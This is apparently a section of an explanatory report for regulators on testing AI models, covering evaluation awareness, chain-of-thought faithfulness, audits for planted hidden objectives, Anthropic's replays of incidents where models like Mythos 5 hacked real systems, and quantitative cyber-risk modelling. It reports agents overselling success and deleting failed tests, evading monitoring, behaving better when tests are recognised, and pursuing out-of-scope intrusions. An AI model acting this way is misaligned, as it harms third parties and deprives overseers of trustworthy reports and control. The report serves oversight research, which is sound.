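Small changes to a test's wording, such as whether and where a short reminder appears, can also greatly change the measured rate of misbehavior. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's real incident from points shortly before harmful actions and added a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time when this message was the last thing it read, and 40% of the time when three of its own turns came after the message. Without the message, it never stopped.

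These rates are also a poor guide to how much harm to expect from customers' use. Anthropic thinks they are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the auditor keeps pressing the model. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real users set impossible tasks. At a 31% rate, 100,000 jobs would include about 3 harmful runs if one job in 10,000 were impossible in this way, and about 3,000 if one in ten were.

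One alternative is to count misbehavior in real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 sessions in which AI agents wrote software. About 2% contained a severe case of overselling success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of software tests, but it had deleted one that it failed to convert. These rates come from work that people wanted done, so they are easier to interpret than rates from an invented scenario. But a regulator can't get these rates before a model is released, and they may not apply to rarer, more dangerous jobs.

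### When a model recognizes the test

The main objection to tests of tendency is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass every one of them and then misbehave with customers. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, write the problem as a subtraction:

ED = P_T − P_D

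P_T is how often the model shows a behavior in conditions that look like a test, and P_D is how often it does so in conditions that look like ordinary use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, so it appears to meet the 10% limit. But if the test conditions suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, ED (P_T − P_D) is −20 points, and the rate in ordinary use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, which is over the limit.

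Running the test more times doesn't show whether a model behaves differently in tests and in ordinary use, because the average can hide the difference. Suppose half of the runs look like tests and half look like ordinary use. One model misbehaves in every run that looks like ordinary use and in none that look like tests, while another misbehaves in half of each kind. Both misbehave in 50% of runs overall. To tell them apart, testers have to give each model the same tasks under both conditions and report the two rates separately, which they can't do for tasks that exist only as tests.

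Some conclusions hold despite this problem, since a successful break-in still proves that the model has the skill. The problem casts much more doubt on a claim that the model rarely misbehaves, because that claim assumes the model acts the same way elsewhere.

Frontier models are good at spotting tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), 12 models judged whether transcripts, the records of what a model read, wrote and did, came from tests or from real use. The frontier models did well above chance. Four openly available models scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on the discrimination measure used earlier, where guessing scores 0.5. But as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, a correct judgment doesn't show that the model had recognized the test while doing the original task.

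Researchers can look for signs that a model recognizes a test in what it writes as it works. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test, but it treats the count as a lower bound because a model may not write down everything that affects its behavior. Figures collected by Vishwarupe and colleagues support this caution. In one evaluation reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's published report on testing the model, the model wrote that it recognized a test about 9% of the time. Using tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, Anthropic found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from a well-known programming benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding. In real conversations, the rate was below 1%.

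The latest figures are higher, but they can be compared only with each other, because the earlier ones come from different measures. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 means that the internal readings link the model's recognition that it is being tested to something it chose or did.

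Developers may find it hard to stop models from becoming more aware that they are being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that tests models, describes a small training run. His team had removed examples that mentioned being tested, but the model still wrote more often about being tested as training went on.

### Does recognition change behavior?

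A model may recognize that it is being tested and still behave as it would have otherwise. cheema's main complaint about the Mythos 5.2 system card is that it gives little or no estimate of how much recognition changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Readers therefore can't tell from the 43% figure alone how much to discount the safety results.

Some experiments suggest that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The results come from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. But the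 two models are closely related, so a regulator can't safely assume that a new model reacts to tests the way the previous version did.

OpenAI and Apollo Research intervened more directly by editing a model's written reasoning. The model took more covert actions when they suppressed reasoning about being tested and fewer when they inserted it, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues. But the same kind of edit had at most a small effect on the answers of openly available reasoning models, according to research cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*.

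Anthropic has also tried suppressing the internal signals that a model is aware of being tested. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* counts this among the most innovative parts of the system card. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the same document, the tools found internal signs of awareness in about 29% of Claude Mythos Preview's audits. Suppressing the signals made the model more willing to help with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even with the signals suppressed, it misbehaved less than two older models did without suppression. Recognizing tests therefore seems to have improved Mythos Preview's results on misuse without accounting for all of its good behavior.

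Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it what the evaluation was for had a substantial one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the success rate in opposite directions.

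Anthropic's hacking test fits this pattern. In every run where a model did something severely harmful, it had correctly stated that part of its surroundings was fake. A model that thinks it is in a test of honesty may become more careful, while one that thinks it is in a hacking game may treat the other characters as fair targets. If so, a regulator can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed margin to every score. The error has to be measured for each model and kind of test, which OpenAI says it is starting to do by tracking the gap between tests and real use.

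Evaluation awareness can distort measures of a model's capabilities as well as its tendencies. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web research benchmark and decrypted its answers. In those cases, the score partly measured how well the model could identify the benchmark. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

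### Reading the model's reasoning

A regulator could know exactly how often a model misbehaves and still not know why. The easiest place to look for a cause is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. An investigator can read it without special tools, and it sometimes contains a plain statement of why the model is about to break a rule.

To test whether a model's written reasoning is a faithful account of how it reached its answer, researchers often add a hint to a question. For example, a model first answers a multiple-choice question with A. The researchers then ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and many studies count the reasoning as unfaithful if it never mentions the professor.

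*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses this setup with three small and medium-sized models and argues that checking whether the written reasoning mentions the hint is misleading. The hint might lead the model to look harder at C and find genuine reasons for it. Those written reasons could then be an honest account of the later steps, even if they omit the hint. A model could also mention the professor without being influenced. Common tests may therefore understate how faithful written reasoning is, or occasionally overstate it.

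Another method is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes and reworded it. If the answer stays the same after the reasoning has been damaged, the reasoning probably wasn't producing it. The results depended on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so showing that a model's reasoning is faithful on arithmetic doesn't show that it is faithful when the model makes decisions during a break-in.

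*Lie to Me* also cites a study that found models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the study covered only three reasoning models and one kind of hint. Other research reviewed in the paper separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect what matters from the text. Reasoning can appear faithful and still leave out a key factor. For a regulator, such an omission is the greater problem, because an investigator who reads a true but incomplete account may propose a fix for the wrong cause.

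### Looking inside the model

Since a model's own account can be incomplete, investigators also look for causes in its internal activity and in the data it was trained on. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether such an investigation could find a hidden objective, in an exercise they called an auditing game. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how one team trained a language model to exploit known errors in the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this. If the reward model wrongly favored long answers, for example, a model with such an objective would pad its answers to score higher.

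Four other teams, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the model. Depending on their access, they could question it, inspect its internal activity and search its training data. Three teams found the objective, relying heavily on samples of the training data. The fourth team had no samples and didn't find it.

This result is encouraging because the model had been trained to keep the objective hidden. But it covers only one model, and four teams are far too few to show which method works best. The importance of training data is also a problem for regulators, because an outside inspector who can only query a model would be in roughly the same position as the team that failed.

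In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the exercise on enough models to measure a success rate. They planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behavior with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two kinds of further training to stop the model from confessing, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

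An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. After a fixed amount of work, it submitted ten guesses, and an AI grader counted the audit as a success if any of them was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another AI model to write many varied passages, had the target continue them, and gave the results to the investigator, all without looking inside the target.

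Tools that inspect or alter internal activity did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, but made almost no difference on the corresponding models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, which pushed the target's internal activity toward honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

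Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could bring up good evidence and still not help, because the investigator underused the tool, couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into the right guess. A stronger investigator might therefore get more out of the same tools. But success also depended heavily on how the researchers had made the target model. The best tool found 86.6% of the behaviors in the easiest group of models but did little better than conversation on the hardest group, and a regulator won't know which group a real model resembles.

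A clean audit is therefore only modest evidence of safety. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behavior, and uses an audit that would find it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.5%. Real audits would raise some false alarms, and *AuditBench* doesn't measure how many because each of its models has a hidden behavior.

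### Explaining four break-ins

After an incident, investigators can work back from a known harm. The four incidents behind Anthropic's tests all happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, then found the fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

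In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's live database. Its written reasoning throughout described the internet it was connected to as a simulation.

Anthropic's first explanation, in July, relied on that reasoning. The company said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that the real targets they attacked were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew this account and said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model had said. It now blames the models' tendencies toward biased reasoning, in which they interpret evidence in whatever way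 justifies carrying on, and recklessness, in which they keep pursuing a task even when that could do harm.

The first evidence for bias comes from a test in which Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of information from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement that the systems were real. The model could recognize the evidence, so an inability to tell real systems from fake ones doesn't explain what happened.

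Anthropic then edited the transcripts to see which edits changed the models' behavior. The table gives some results, including two for an unreleased research model that had broken into another company's system after its assigned target shut down.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to the upload | Out-of-bounds actions stayed at about 45% |
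| Mythos 5 | Added an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet | Attempts to upload by the original route fell to 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was a long-established business | Actions against it stayed at about two-thirds (69% before, 67% after) |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Actions against it fell from 69% to 23% |
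| Research model | Put a statement that the target was real into its reasoning | It backed off every time, compared with 5.5% before |
| Research model | Let it end an impossible task without penalty, soon after its target shut down | It gave up the task every time |

The first result is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. After the signs were added, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. If the model had attacked because of a mistaken belief, largely correcting that belief should have made it attack less. Only an explicit statement had that effect, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

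Opus 4.7's behavior needs a different explanation. It had already written that its target was a real company, so information about the company's history added nothing new. Its behavior depended on whether it had permission, but it mentioned permission in only 1.5% of replays unless prompted. The original instructions did not specify which systems were in scope.

One transcript is a poor guide to whether a behavior will happen again. In the real incident, the research model recognized a company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its apparent good judgment in the original run may have been luck.

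### What the evidence rules out

Anthropic found no sign that the models were coordinating with other agents, pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to hide what they had done. It also found no evidence that Mythos 5 was knowingly misreading its situation, though the model's answers were suspiciously inconsistent. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that its operators wouldn't read, and in 13% otherwise.

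The internal evidence is weaker. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them a tool that translates internal activity into sentences produced a description of something real. This could mean the model represented doubts it didn't write down. But the tool sometimes makes things up, and Anthropic treats the result as only suggestive.

Relying on a model's written reasoning is risky for monitoring as well as for explanation. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI model that reviews transcripts, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning about a simulation, and about 50% when Anthropic removed that reasoning. In the research model's case, though, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused. An investigator probably needs to review the actions both with and without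 the reasoning.

Anthropic also looked for a cause in training and found no single cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training, which counts against the idea that training steadily rewarded the habit. A narrower form, in which a model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that a website was simulated, was more common in Mythos 5 than in most other recent models.

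The best evidence about training comes from an experiment by Anthropic. When it trained the final version of Mythos 5, it left out some exercises that teach a model to respect limits, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It later continued training a half-trained copy with a broader set of these exercises. In simulated scenarios, the copy averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most severely biased, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

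A related experiment added a suspected cause instead of removing one. In a simplified version of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents, none of Anthropic's eight production models attacked the simulated target. A version of Opus 4.8 did so in 38% of runs after training that encouraged reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task as intended). This shows that such training can produce the behavior, but not that it caused the real break-in.

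### Explanations a regulator can use

A regulator can use an explanation if it correctly predicts what will change once the company removes the cause, and if others can check the prediction. The July account of the incidents fails the first requirement, because Mythos 5 acted almost the same way when there were stronger signs that the situation was real. The account of Opus 4.7 does much better, because it predicts that clear limits on authorization will prevent most attacks of this kind, and in replays they did.

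The same remedy would work less well for Mythos 5, because the effect of a reminder faded within three turns and the model's run lasted more than 1,800 actions. A regulator who accepted "unclear instructions" as the cause of all four incidents would therefore approve a fix that suits one model but not another. The training explanation is more general, but the evidence for it comes from Anthropic's own simulated scenarios, and the extra exercises reduced biased reasoning but did not eliminate it.

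Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate with wide access to transcripts and staff. Outsiders can read the transcript and dispute Anthropic's interpretation, but they would need access to the model to repeat the replays.

A second investigation, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), examines the British institute's tests, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic published it in October alongside an independent report, so readers can check one account of the incident against the other. The institute had enabled internet access on purpose, which is further evidence that a configuration error can't fully explain the model's behavior.

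Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than edited replays or internal readings, because researchers have more experience with them. A regulator has good reason to rely more on the replays. They don't depend on the model's account of itself, and an outsider could repeat them without a copy of the model's weights, given permission to send it altered transcripts. Their main weakness is that they start partway through a run, when the model may just be continuing what it was already doing. Runs from the beginning are a better check, but they bring back the problem of the model recognizing the test.

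An explanation should also affect how risky a company considers its models. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low," citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. The change is in the right direction, but neither rating is a prediction that a regulator could test.

In the running example, the company might say that its model broke into the supplier's network because the customer's task was impossible and the model had no way to end it. The regulator could ask the company to commit in advance to a numerical prediction, for example that such break-ins will fall from 30% of impossible tasks to below 2% once the model can stop without penalty. Outside testers would then write 150 new tasks as similar as possible to real customers' jobs, keep them private, and run the model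 on them with and without the change. If the changed model stayed within its limits in all 150, the testers could say with 95% confidence that its break-in rate on tasks of that kind was below about 2%. If it still broke into networks in 20% of them, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete, and the company would have to look for another cause before selling the model again.

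## How is a test score turned into an estimate of harm?

GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the AI Security Institute's hardest practice network in all 12 of its runs. A score like this measures a hazard. To estimate the risk, such as how much damage criminals would do with the model in a year, a regulator also needs to know how many gangs would use it, how often they would attack, how well their victims defend themselves, and what each successful attack costs.

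The same test score can mean very different levels of risk. A model that is good at exploiting a flaw in old file-sharing software is dangerous if thousands of hospitals still run that software, and nearly harmless if they have all updated it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about companies' safety frameworks, many of which rely on capability tests alone.

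SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored those frameworks, has developed a method for turning a test score into an estimate of harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

### Tools from nuclear engineering

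Engineers in other industries have long had to estimate the chance of accidents that have rarely or never happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, traces their approach to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study used two kinds of diagram, fault trees and event trees, to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure.

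Analysts build a fault tree by starting with the harm and working backwards to its causes. For a gang to lock a hospital's files, it must get into the network *and* spread through it *and* reach the backups. To get in, it needs a stolen password *or* a flaw in the software. When every event is necessary, analysts multiply the probabilities. When either of two independent routes is enough, and their chances of working are a and b, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Routes with chances of 30% and 20% therefore have a combined chance of 44%.

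An event tree starts with a first event and branches forwards. If the first event is a gang breaking in, an alarm either goes off or doesn't, and the staff either react in time or don't. If the alarm works 70% of the time and the staff stop 90% of the gangs that trigger it, 63% of break-ins end there and 37% continue.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects. Arrows link the variables, and each variable has a set of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. The network can include a factor that affects several steps, such as a gang's skill. It also lets analysts update their estimates. If a gang gets past a difficult defense, it is probably skilled, so it is more likely to succeed at the next step.

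Most of the numbers in these diagrams are uncertain. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value for each number from its plausible range, calculates the resulting loss, and repeats this thousands of times. Analysts can then report the average loss and, for example, the loss that only 5% of the runs exceeded.

### A worked example

SaferAI's method combines these tools in one formula:

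harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 gangs each attempt four ransom attacks on hospitals a year. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each success does $2 million of damage. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The expected harm is

50 × 4 × 0.05 × $2 million = $20 million a year

The 5% is itself a product, because the attack has several steps that all have to work. The gang might have a 50% chance of getting in, 50% of running its software without detection, 50% of gaining an administrator's powers, 50% of spreading to the important machines, and 80% of locking the files:

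0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.05

Now suppose the company releases its hacking model. Ten more gangs take up this kind of crime because it has become easier, and every gang has time for six attempts instead of four. The model raises the chance of getting in from 50% to 80% and leaves the other steps unchanged, so the overall chance of success rises to 8%. Gangs also get better at picking out valuable files, and the damage from each success rises to $2.2 million. The expected harm is now

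60 × 6 × 0.08 × $2.2 million ≈ $63 million a year

This is 3.2 times the baseline, although none of the four factors even doubled. The table shows how much each one contributed.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 50 | 60 | 1.2 | 16% |
| Attempts per gang | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 35% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 | 41% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.2 million | 1.1 | 8% |
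| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $63 million | 3.2 | 100% |

Each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the product, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. For the number of gangs, the share is ln 1.2 / ln 3.17, or about 16%. Murray and colleagues use a more general technique called Shapley values, which gives the same shares when the factors are simply multiplied together.

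A regulator could use the table to choose between safeguards, but a safeguard can remove more of the increase in harm than the share listed for the factor it limits. If the company limited each customer's use so tightly that gangs went back to four attempts, the harm would fall from $63 million to $42 million. That removes about half of the $43 million increase, though the table's share for extra attempts is only 35%, because extra attempts do more damage when each one is also more likely to succeed.

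### Choosing the attacks and estimating the baseline

The first of SaferAI's six steps is to choose the attacks to study. An attack scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method, and Murray and colleagues calculate that standard lists of these would give 560 combinations. For the cyber study, SaferAI kept nine, favoring attacks that had been common, that the attackers could realistically carry out, and that AI seemed likely to affect. The nine range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to state spies who steal defense secrets.

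The second step is to divide each scenario into the four factors, and the attack into stages. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 "tactics," such as gaining initial access and moving between machines. The researchers leave out any tactic an attacker could do without, because they multiply the stages' probabilities together and each extra stage lowers the estimated chance of success.

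It isn't obvious how finely to divide an attack. Experts find a narrow stage easier to estimate, and researchers can more easily match it with a benchmark. But a detailed list of stages leaves out routes that nobody thought of. Experts may also imagine different attacks while estimating different stages, in which case the product of their estimates doesn't describe any real attack.

The third step is to estimate the harm without AI. The cyber study gives this baseline in full for one scenario, in which criminal groups of about ten people break into small and medium-sized businesses, steal their data, lock their files and demand a ransom. The table gives the most likely value of each factor and, where the study provides one, a range meant to contain the true value with 90% confidence.

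| Factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | – | 6.4% | – |
| Average ransom per success, including victims who don't pay | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

Multiplying the most likely values gives about $104 million a year. A Monte Carlo simulation would probably give an average above that, mainly because the number of groups could be far above ten but not far below it.

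The figure of ten groups depends on a series of assumptions. Murray and colleagues start with about 700 affiliates (criminals who use a larger gang's ransomware in return for a share of the profits). They assume that 200 of these are ten-person groups, that 40% of those groups attack businesses of this size, that 40% of those both steal and lock files, and that 29% of those get in by exploiting a software flaw. Some of these percentages come from industry surveys and others are guesses.

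The study estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways: 150 based on a group's working hours, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on the income needed to keep a group together. It settled on 200. The estimate of 350 assumes that about 10% of attempts succeed, but the success rates for the stages in the study multiply to only 6.4%, which would have given about 550 attempts.

Even for a common crime, people know very little about the baseline, because gangs don't publish their failures and victims often hide their losses. But because the reasoning is public, an investigator who knows that 40 such groups exist can replace the figure of ten and recalculate the total.

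SaferAI also has an outside specialist review each baseline. To check that reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for those three. The reviewer objected to all of them. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and could catch only errors that an expert would recognize.

### Linking scores to the factors

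The fourth step is to choose key risk indicators for the AI model's ability. SaferAI chose benchmarks over uplift studies because anyone can cheaply repeat a benchmark on a new model. The cyber study uses Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find. The researchers ordered each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picked five levels.

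No formula converts a benchmark score into a gang's chance of success, so the fifth step is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting numerical judgments. The researchers ask each expert to suppose that a certain benchmark task is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, and that a gang has full access to the model. The expert then estimates the gang's chance of, say, getting into the victim's network.

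Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts then discuss their reasons in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters and estimate everything again on their own. This helps them learn from one another without simply adopting the first speaker's view.

SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part in the study, and nine agreed. Each had to give 50 sets of estimates for the scenario about smaller businesses alone (ten factors at five levels of difficulty), and the whole process takes weeks or months. The human experts therefore estimated the effect of AI in only that scenario.

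For all nine scenarios, the researchers used simulated experts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity professionals, such as a malware specialist and a former intelligence analyst, and asked it to give the estimates each of them would give. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. The program picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Then it repeats the process with another random expert. Each run uses only one expert's numbers because two experts may have had different attacks in mind, so one's estimate of how many gangs there are might not fit with the other's estimate of how often they succeed.

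### What the cyber study found

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI ability. The lower level was the state of the art in October 2025, when the best models they considered solved 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. The higher level was that of a hypothetical model that could solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks. Claude Mythos Preview has since reached that level on Cybench.

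Expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios at the lower level, and the estimates rose considerably further at the higher level. No single factor explained most of the increases, and neither amateurs nor professionals consistently benefited more from AI.

The largest increase at the lower level was in phishing by amateurs. The simulated experts reasoned that AI models could already research victims and write convincing personal emails. This is plausible, but neither benchmark tests a model's ability to deceive people. The scores on hacking puzzles therefore add little to this estimate, which mostly reflects Claude's prior assumptions about AI and phishing.

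In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransom attacks on large companies, the estimated harm fell. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts often wrote that AI tools of the time would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. The experts' ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which can lower an average even when the best guess goes up.

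An invented example shows how. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the study calculates the average as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the baseline estimate runs from 1 to 100 attackers, with 10 most likely, the average is 23.5. A simulated expert might estimate that AI raises the most likely number to 11 but give a range of only 8 to 14. The average then falls to 11, less than half the baseline average, even though the most likely number rose.

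The two falls are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders spies or ransom gangs. The same effect may also have hidden part of the increase in the other seven scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using them to set priorities instead. Even setting priorities this way needs care, because the size of the distortion probably varies between scenarios.

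### Human and simulated experts

Both groups estimated the scenario about smaller businesses, so their answers can be compared directly. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were often lower, by as much as 70%.

Multiplying the factors makes such differences much larger. If estimates of the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% too low, the total would be 2.7% of the right figure (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). In the study, the two groups' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

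The simulated experts may still be right, since nobody knows the true values. The human experts also made mistakes. One estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Some experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as might be expected, but for others the distance from the average had almost no connection to the width of the range.

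According to Murray and colleagues, the full set of scenarios needs thousands of estimates, which few human experts have the time or knowledge to provide. They give this as a reason to let an AI model judge the dangers of AI models, even though a regulator might object. AI models would be useful even if they only matched human forecasters, because they are much faster and cheaper.

This is a reasonable argument for developing the technique, but the cyber study doesn't show that simulated experts are good enough yet. All five were the same AI model with different job descriptions, so they probably shared many of the same errors. They agreed with one another more than the human experts did, which could easily be mistaken for confidence. They also sometimes estimated less harm from a model that could solve harder tasks, even though they were told it could also solve all the easier ones. In separate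 tests, Murray and colleagues found that simulated estimates closely followed those of one group of human experts but not a second group's.

Where simulated and human experts disagree, the simulated experts usually estimate less risk. A regulator who relied on them alone would therefore be more likely to approve a dangerous model than to block a safe one. It would be better to use them to estimate every factor cheaply, then ask human experts to check the few that affect the total most, starting with the quantities.

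### Starting from a threshold

SaferAI's method starts with attacks and ends with an estimate of harm in money. Jackson and colleagues would start with a risk threshold, such as the point at which a model gives "meaningful" help to low-skilled attackers who want to damage infrastructure. They would break the threshold down into measurable variables, such as the attacker's skill, the quality of the code the model writes and the strength of the target's defenses, and connect them in a Bayesian network. The network would then show how close a model is to the threshold, whereas most company frameworks now determine only whether the model has crossed it.

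The network would combine test results, records of real attacks and expert opinion. One way to do this is to treat an opinion as a set of imaginary test results. Suppose an expert thinks a model will write professional-quality attack code 30% of the time, and the researchers count this opinion as ten tests, three of them successful. If the model then succeeds in 12 of 20 real tests, the new estimate is (3 + 12) / (10 + 20), or 50%. As real tests accumulate, the expert's opinion affects the estimate less.

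SaferAI's risk models are Bayesian networks too, but simpler ones. The probability of each stage depends only on the previous stage and a benchmark score. This is enough to calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but not, for example, how success at one stage should change the estimate for any other.

A fuller network could do that, but experts would have to supply far more numbers. If a variable has three causes, each with three possible states, they need to give probabilities for 27 combinations. Jackson and colleagues expect early networks to be small or medium-sized and to answer fairly narrow questions, and they use phishing as an example. Their approach fits well with laws that depend on thresholds, but someone still has to choose the threshold, and a network built around a bad one will measure the wrong thing, however precise its results are.

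### Broad bands instead of exact figures

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto and colleagues propose a less exact method. Murray and colleagues summarize its main formula as

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that." If a model has a 90% chance of having the capability, people have a 10% chance of misusing it, and misuse leads to harm 5% of the time, the chance of harm is 0.45%, or about 1 in 220. The assessor would report only a wide band, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100." A table then converts the band and the severity of the harm, which ranges from marginal to globally catastrophic, into one of ten risk levels.

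The method also includes a more systematic search for hazards. In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues explain that assessors review a system's capabilities, its knowledge, its tools and access, and the areas of society it could affect. They trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms, and backwards from harms to the system's features. This may reveal dangers that a list of familiar attacks would miss, although Murray and colleagues warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

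Wide bands reflect the uncertainty better when experts disagree by a factor of ten, but they can hide important changes. In the worked example, the hacking model raised the expected harm from $20 million to $63 million a year, and an assessor who used a band from $10 million to $100 million would have reported no change.

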